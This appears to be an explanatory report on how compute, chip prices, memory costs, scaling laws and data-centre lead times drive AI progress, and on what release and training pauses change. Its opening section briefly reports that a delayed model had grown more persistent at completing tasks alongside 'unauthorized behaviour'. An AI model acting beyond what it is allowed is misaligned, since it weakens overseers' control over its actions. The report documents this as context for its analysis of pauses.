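# How hardware cost and compute scale drive AI progress, and what a release pause changes

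## What compute is, and where work on a model can be paused

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and it also means the chips that do the calculating. AI developers have improved their models largely by using more compute. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) attributes much of the recent gain to enlarging existing kinds of system, with more data, more calculation and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a smaller part to scientific breakthroughs. The compute behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI models and hardware. In 2026 developers began to withhold finished models and to stop some of their training, and the effect of these pauses on progress is not obvious.

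On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI still had the model after the announcement, and people outside the company lost nothing they already had. But OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, which affected work on the next model. To judge whether AI progress had slowed, one has to know how developers make a model, what they use their chips for, and which part of the work a given announcement stops.

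### Four uses for the same chips

Engineers measure computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and rate a chip by how many FLOP it can do per second. According to Our World in Data, one high-end graphics card running at full speed for a year completes about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest training run on record as of January 2025 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 45,000 years of work for that card.

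Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a scorer marks the results, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

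Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. It happens whenever a customer types a question, and also during RL, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. Developers have recently improved answers by letting models reason at length before replying, so each answer takes more compute than it used to.

Research experiments can use more chips than training the finished product, though they get less public attention. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers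 whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Three companies are also a small sample, although they differ a good deal in size and business.

All four uses draw on one stock of chips. In an analysis of what GPT-5 cost to run, Epoch AI assumed that about 40% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, which leaves the larger part for training and research. When a developer stops one kind of work, it can move the chips to another. The uses are also becoming harder to separate. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said the company's models are essentially always in training, whereas OpenAI used to stop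 at a certain point. That makes it harder to tell from outside what a "training pause" covers.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The compute in a training run is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A run might use 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Suppose each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of chip capacity. Chips do not reach their top speed in practice, partly because they wait for data from memory and from one another. If they achieve 40% of it, the run uses 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs at probably above 10^26 FLOP.

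The 40% is the least certain of the four numbers. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. In that range, the same run would yield only 1.3 to 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. They also assumed that an hour of chip time costs $1.50 to $3.00, so the example run's 240 million chip-hours would cost $360 million to $720 million.

Because the numbers multiply, a developer can make up for less of one with more of another. For example, half as many chips running for twice as long give the same total. A two-week stop in the middle of the 100 days reduces total compute by 14% if the end date is fixed, but doesn't reduce it if the developer finishes two weeks later.

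### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, in which a model's error falls predictably as compute grows, but by less and less for each further unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

where L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen), C is compute, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Researchers fit the positive constants A and α to their data. For language models α is usually small, so a large multiplication of compute brings a modest reduction in loss.

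The idea that a language model's performance often follows predictably from its size, data and compute is older than ChatGPT. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) traces it to a 2017 report by Hestness and colleagues. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found smooth trends, some spanning more than seven powers of ten. Their exponent for compute was about 0.050, which means that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues separated the loss caused by having too few parameters from the loss caused by having too little data, so that a developer could work out how to divide a compute budget between model size and data.

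Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), with 2 used to make the prediction and 4 to work out the corrections. Later papers kept this rule of thumb. By that rule, the run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP could train a trillion-parameter model on about 58 trillion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their scaling curves but expected one eventually, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local fit whose slope varies from one setting to another. RL seems to follow a differently shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that RL scores rise along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and that the early part of a run predicts where it will end. However, its largest run took 100,000 chip-hours, about 1/2,400 as many as in the example above.

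A developer cannot predict from a smooth fall in loss which abilities will appear at which model size. Our World in Data notes that early language models failed at three-digit addition and that larger ones succeeded rather suddenly, although some researchers think the suddenness comes from how the tests were scored.

### From pretraining to public release

A model goes through several overlapping stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which RL and other late training turn into something that can do jobs. The developer then uses the model in its own work, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be deployed elsewhere. After internal deployment, the developer may give limited access to chosen customers or testers,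 and may finally release the model to the public.

Internal deployment affects the pace of AI development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research. A model that no customer has used may therefore be helping to build its successor. Outsiders get only partial information about such models. In July 2025, for example, an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The public knew about this ability but could not use it because OpenAI had not released the model.

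### Five kinds of pause

A release pause delays or cancels public access to a model that already exists. The developer doesn't sell the model, and most outsiders can't test it. Training and internal use can continue, and the chips that would have served the public can be used for research. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was a release pause, though it overlapped with a stop in training.

A developer can instead stop one training run. It saves the partly trained model, uses the chips for other runs and experiments, and resumes later from the same point. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

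Halting all training of a firm's most capable ("frontier") models goes further, but how far depends on the wording. If the halt covers only final training runs, about nine-tenths of research spending on compute could continue, based on Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 was broader. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reported that it covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models, and that RL and internal inference resumed together on 1 October. Even a broad halt doesn't stop rivals' work, sales of existing products or orders for new chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably lies outside frontier AI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to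 control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

If training stopped at all firms, no rival could use the time to get ahead. Chip production, data-centre construction and inference for the public would continue, as would research into better methods unless an agreement covered it. Chips would pile up with no large training run to use them, creating unused room to raise capability quickly, which is called an overhang. Something similar can happen without a pause. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet data-centre construction continued, and Epoch AI concluded that training runs could later grow fast. Beaumont reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, which is well short of an agreement to stop.

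A pause in chip production would stop the total stock of chips from growing, but existing chips would keep running. Training, inference and releases would continue, and a developer could still enlarge a training run by moving chips from inference, getting more out of each chip or running for longer. The effect would appear slowly and outlast the pause, because the stock would remain smaller than it otherwise would have been unless factories later made up the lost production.

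### Three meanings of progress

People who argue about whether a pause slows progress often mean different things by "progress". Some mean the best capability that exists anywhere, including in unreleased models. Others mean the best capability the public can use, or how fast developers are improving their models.

A release pause stops public capability from rising but does not change existing capability. If training continues, the difference between the two, called the internal-public gap, widens. The pause could raise or lower the rate of improvement, because the developer loses revenue and user feedback but has more chips for research. A training pause lowers the rate of improvement, at least for a while, but public capability can keep rising as the developer releases models it had already finished. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore kept public capability lower than it would have been,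 and any slowdown in developing better models must come mainly from the training pause the week before.

Following any of these over time takes a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model that Epoch AI combines from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability for every model, and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark, so that together they best reproduce the scores on record:

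expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI measures model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4, and a model at 140 should score about 25% on it and a model at 150 about 72%.

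Epoch AI calculates the ECI from benchmark scores alone, without using compute or release dates, so researchers can compare the index with compute without circular reasoning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, likens the ECI to IQ because modelling assumptions set the intervals, and a step from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain as one from 150 to 160. Any finding that progress has sped up or slowed in ECI points is uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that its developer keeps private therefore has no ECI unless somebody publishes its results, so the index tracks publicly available models more closely than it tracks all existing models.

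## What the records show about chips, prices and data centres

Many of the public figures on AI hardware are estimates by Epoch AI, because developers and chip makers publish little. Its dashboard of 5 November 2026 shows language models' training compute growing fivefold a year, which compounds to about 10,000 times since 2020. Epoch AI's list of key findings gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Over five years, that range compounds to an increase of between about 1,000 and nearly 8,000 times. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a slower rate over a longer period, 4.1-fold a year since 2010, for the most notable AI models of all kinds.

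The data on training compute are weakest for the most recent period. In spring 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No reliable figures exist for the closed models of 2026 because their developers do not disclose parameters or training details. If the trend held, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can check this. The fivefold rate is therefore better supported for the years up to 2025 than for the months in which developers began to pause.

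Epoch AI's main series cover different periods:

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | no start date given |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4× | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 (about 6× in 2023) |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023 to 2025 |
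| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 2.3× | since mid-2024 |

The rates for data centres are conversions of doubling times, seven months for computing power and ten for electrical power.

### How much of the growth is spending

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so the growth rates of the two should multiply to the growth rate of training compute. They nearly do: 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. To compare the contributions of two factors that multiply, one takes logarithms:

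share from spending = ln 3.5 / ln 5.2 ≈ 0.76

share from cheaper computation = ln 1.49 / ln 5.2 ≈ 0.24

Higher spending therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth. If budgets had stayed flat, training compute would have grown about 1.5-fold each year instead of fivefold.

The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the training series starts in 2020 and the performance-per-dollar series covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI also gives the 49% a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, which puts the share of growth from cheaper computation between 20% and 29%. A comparison in which the periods match gives a similar result. Epoch AI found that between 2019 and 2025 the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost doubled each year. By the same arithmetic, spending accounts for 76% of the growth. Both comparisons rely on Epoch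 AI's data, but they use different datasets.

Growth that depends on spending can continue only while someone funds it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The large cloud companies are nearing the limit of what they can pay out of current income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, and Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

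### Why performance per dollar rises in steps

To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The totals cover 24 types of chip. Speed is measured as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so that chips built for different number formats can be added together. Adjusted for inflation, speed per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025.

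Almost none of this improvement came from price cuts on existing chips. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a modest fall given that the chip was by then a generation old. Average performance per dollar improves mainly when buyers move to a new chip. From 2023 to mid-2024 they mostly bought H100s and the related H200s, and performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. One Blackwell product, the GB300, gives 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and in the last quarter of 2025 buyers spent $32 billion on it and only $0.6 billion on the H100 and H200. The 49% annual rate averages a period of slow growth and a jump, so it is a poor estimate for any single year.

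The figure also averages over buyers who face very different costs. Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit. A developer that doesn't design its own chips can't get them at Google's cost.

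Purchase prices also leave out large costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which follows a similar measure, excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure, and Epoch AI's series leaves out the server around the chip too. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $35 billion when Epoch AI described it. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly twice the price of an H100.

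### Rents and memory prices in 2026

Epoch AI's price series ends in December 2025, and prices then began to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 but reached $2.35 by March 2026, and that capacity available without a contract had sold out. Later in 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from Ornn Data, calculated that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported these figures and added that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

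Sellers of computing capacity make stronger claims. Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data-centre company Crusoe, said that H100s now rent for more than when they came out in 2023, according to 고's Korean-language article *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. An executive at Nebius, which rents out AI chips, expected all capacity due to open in 2027 to sell out. Both companies gain if investors believe this, as do venture capital firms that back AI businesses. The price indexes point the same way, though they differ on the level. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure was a preliminary median of 36 listings.

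The price of a given amount of computing speed fell until the end of 2025 for companies that bought chips, but rose through 2026 for companies that rented them. The training run in the earlier worked example used 240 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $410 million at the H100 rate of October 2025 and $660 million at the transaction price a year later. The two prices come from different kinds of contract, so the increase is only approximate, but no reading of the data comes close to the one-third fall that 49% more performance per dollar would bring. Switching to newer chips may not help renters either. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, about 3.5 times the October transaction price of an H100, so the B200 saves money only on work that it does more than 3.5 times as fast. The increase affects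 developers with long fixed-price contracts or their own chips later, or not at all.

Memory has become a large part of the cost. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers) mounted right beside the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, HBM and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025; factories could have made more processors. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports, citing the market researcher Counterpoint, that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

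*Memory Prices Soar*, published in August 2026 by the market research firm TrendForce, estimated that memory would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. If these forecasts held, spending on everything other than memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. The three-quarters share calculated above assumes that compute rises with spending, as it used to. But with memory prices climbing this fast, a good part of the extra money buys no additional compute.

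Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. According to UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, TrendForce expected output to keep growing through 2028. It expected price rises for ordinary DRAM to taper off in 2027 and prices to fall in 2028, or from late 2027 if demand weakened. Both forecasts could be right for a while, because Han's sources described manufacturers restricting shipments, which they can do without cutting production.

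HBM seems likely to stay expensive for longer. 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, reports that TrendForce forecast a 121% rise in its average price in 2027 and expected chip designers to first consider stacks of 8 layers instead of 12. The same supply of memory would then equip 50% more chips, each with a third less memory. Counts of chips or FLOP would show healthy growth, even though each chip could hold less of a model.

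### Training runs and the stock of chips

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the supply of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of the stock that the run needs doubles every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts all the AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it, as in the earlier example, together they could perform about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 took about 0.3% of that. If that share doubled every year, a single run would need the full capacity of the world's AI chips after eight or nine years.

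A single developer runs out much sooner, because it owns only part of the stock and also needs chips for its customers and experiments. Using spending figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. It expected the leading developers to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for only another one or two years, by moving chips from other work. For example, suppose a developer uses 10% of its compute for its largest run. If the run grows fivefold a year and the stock 2.2-fold, the share reaches 23% after one year and 52% after two, and in the third year the run needs more chips than the company has.

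Later estimates of developers' growth are higher. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, it estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. At fourfold growth a year, the developer in the example could continue for about ten years. But it would be growing faster than the world's supply, so it would have to take chips from everyone else. That is easier now than it will be later, because most AI compute is still outside the leading developers.

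The supply figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates them from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and press coverage. Even for the last quarter of 2023, which is fairly well documented, its estimate of 422,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s sold has a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000. Epoch AI calls its error ranges for Huawei's chips "relatively unprincipled" and some of its Amazon numbers speculative. The data record sales, and a chip may sit unused for months after it is sold until a building and power are ready. Epoch AI also converts every chip into H100-equivalents by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which is a poor guide to its memory or its links to other chips.

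The growth rate of the supply also depends on the period and on which chips are counted. The installed computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019, according to Epoch AI, while the total for all major designers grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Nvidia's sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant and suggests that a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could explain the apparent slowdown. Nvidia is also only part of the market, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

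### The longest worthwhile training run

Developers have also raised training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest when they came out, and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The growth rates since 2020 imply a share of about a fifth.

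There is an economic limit to this. A developer that starts a run commits itself to the chips and methods of that day. If it waits, it can start with better ones, and at some point a shorter run begun later produces a better model by the same finishing date. Let d be the length of the run in years and r the yearly rate of improvement in hardware and methods together. For a fixed finishing date, the value of the run is then proportional to

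d × e^(−r × d)

A longer training run does more computation, but it has to start earlier, with worse technology. The best length in years is d = 1/r, where r is the combined exponential rate at which methods and hardware improve each year. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35 times a year. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

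Small departures from the best length make little difference. By the same formula, a run of a full year is worth only about 6% less than one of 8.6 months. But the best length depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which researchers know poorly. Epoch AI allows for twofold to sixfold improvement a year, and its 90% interval for the best length is 6 to 14 months. It estimates that actual runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation also treats the technology as fixed at the start of a run, although Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through.

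If training time stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute drops from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4). Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, at one site or several. The formula also applies to pauses. Methods and hardware keep improving while a half-finished run is in storage, so the developer may do better to start a new run than to resume the old one.

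### Data centres and lead times

Chips need buildings and electricity, which take longer to arrange than the chips themselves. Developers can build a site that draws a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes, in about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. On the assumptions above, the whole site could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the training compute of Grok 4.

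The record looks set to grow more slowly after that. In a June 2026 list of sites and plans, Epoch AI had nothing larger than Colossus 2 opening before October 2027, when a site for Google DeepMind called Goodnight should reach 2 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028, but the record would be about 6 million by then if it kept doubling every seven months from the 1.5 million of November 2026. Plans change, and the June list put Colossus 2 at only 1.1 million. Epoch AI estimated that by September the data covered 44% of the world's AI compute, so a larger site could be missing, though satellite images and building permits make the biggest ones hard to hide.

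Long construction times limit how much a short pause can affect the supply of compute. Most of the sites opening in 2027 and early 2028 are already under construction. If a developer stops training for a few weeks but doesn't change its orders, the buildings will open and the chips will arrive on the same dates.

Epoch AI has argued that construction times will slow the growth of compute itself. Nobody knows what a model with a thousand times the compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much, so investors are likely to go in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to see what one step earns before paying for the next. The wait is the lead time, from planning a project to putting its model into use. It grows with the size of the project, because larger projects run into slower constraints:

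| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

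Epoch AI estimates from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time of the analysis. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would push the date to about 2035. The delay is five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, because delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

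Epoch AI raised some objections to its own analysis. Investors might learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product, and a government in a hurry could pay for everything at once. Developers can also sometimes build much faster than usual. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. The estimate of a year per tenfold step is also rough. Near the end of the analysis, Epoch AI changes it to eight months and says it could be four.

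Events since then have mostly moved faster than the analysis assumed. It projected that Hyperion would be finished in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the start, but the site is now planned to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year rather than 2.2-fold. However, the roughly 15 months without a new record site are consistent with larger projects taking longer. The argument seems broadly sound, since factories and power plants take years to build, but the 2035 date depends on a growth rate that already looks too low.

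### Capacity to run agents

FLOP are a poor guide to how much work the newer chips can do when running a trained model. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the preceding text from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The problem is worst for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, because the record grows as they work.

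Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Combining the index with its sales data, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity measured by 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. RL and automated research both consist largely of running agents, so a developer's ability to do either may have grown nearly twice as fast as its compute capacity. The index doesn't measure how much of that capacity developers used.

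Demand seems to have grown even faster, since rental prices have risen. Epoch AI expects a shortage that hits long agentic tasks hardest and makes access to the best models more expensive. Memory could also limit capacity. If chip designers do put a third less memory on each chip in 2027, the number of chips will grow faster than the capacity to run agents, and large models will need to be spread over more chips.

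## How engineering calculations set the size of the next model

Hardware limits a model's size in two ways. A developer needs enough compute to train the model, and enough closely linked memory to run it at a speed and price that users will accept. Engineers can estimate both limits from chip specifications before training starts. A developer can train a larger model by adding more chips of the same kind, but often needs a new server or rack design to run it well.

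### From a compute budget to a number of parameters

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less text. To find the best compromise, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with the formula

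loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A fixed budget fixes the product of N and D, and the loss is then lowest when

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At that point, a little more compute would help equally whether it was used for parameters or tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β were almost equal. If they are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is D / N = (B / A)^(1/α) for every compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with an exponent of about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, this ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, which developers adopted as a rule of thumb.

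Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

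The earlier example of a training run used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best size is

N = √(3.5 × 10^26 / (6 × 20)) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12

or 1.7 trillion parameters, trained on 34 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took only about 1/600 of that compute, so this is a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their data in three ways, with slightly different results. The fit in which size grows fastest leads to about 1.7 trillion parameters at this budget, but the one in which it grows slowest leads to only about 0.8 trillion. They also saw signs that growth in the best size slows at high budgets, which favours the lower figure.

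Developers often choose a smaller model than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies, because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every day. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Following the 20-token rule with the same compute would have produced a model about ten times as large, which would have been better but much more expensive to run.

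### Total and active parameters

The calculation changes when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The active parameters are those in the chosen experts and the shared parts of the model. Training compute is then about 6 × active parameters × tokens, regardless of the model's total parameter count.

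Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained such models at Apple with between 0% and 98% of the experts inactive. With a fixed compute budget, the loss kept falling as they made the models sparser, meaning that a smaller share of the experts was active. The best sparse models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, so the same budget paid for more training text. Their charts suggest that the best number of tokens per active parameter is roughly three times as high as in an ordinary model when one parameter in eight is active, and six times as high when one in thirty is. Meta's tests for Llama 3 put the ratio for an ordinary model at about 40 at large budgets, which gives ratios of 120 and 240 for the sparse models. For the run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the results are:

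| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters active, older rule | 20 | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 34 trillion |
| One in 8 active | 120 | 0.7 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 84 trillion |
| One in 30 active | 240 | 0.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 118 trillion |

The same compute budget can therefore produce models that differ ninefold in total size. The sparse rows are less certain than the first row because Abnar and colleagues used at most 10^21 FLOP per run, about 1/350,000 of the budget in the table. They also found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, possibly because sparser models do less calculation per token. If total size is fixed, they found, making a model sparser helps only up to a point.

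Abnar and colleagues counted only FLOP, leaving out memory and the movement of data between chips. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) included both in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. When they counted only FLOP, they also found that sparser models were always better, up to the limit of their data at 98.5% inactive. They then calculated what four servers with Nvidia B200 chips could train in five days. The sparsest models used the chips so inefficiently that the servers could not finish the planned training in that time, and a less sparse model reached a lower loss. The best total size therefore depends on the machines, even for training.

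### Why running a model needs linked memory

To generate each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the stored record of the preceding text from memory. A sparse model uses only a few experts per token, but a server handles many users' requests at once, and their tokens go to different experts. The chips therefore have to read nearly all the parameters at every step. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model occupies and largely how long the reading takes, while the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters.

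In a scale-up domain, such as a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, the chips all read their parts of the model at the same time and combine the results over fast links. If the model doesn't fit into one domain, the developer can divide it among several and pass each token from one to the next. The user then waits for each domain in turn, so developers prefer to fit a model into one domain or a short chain of domains.

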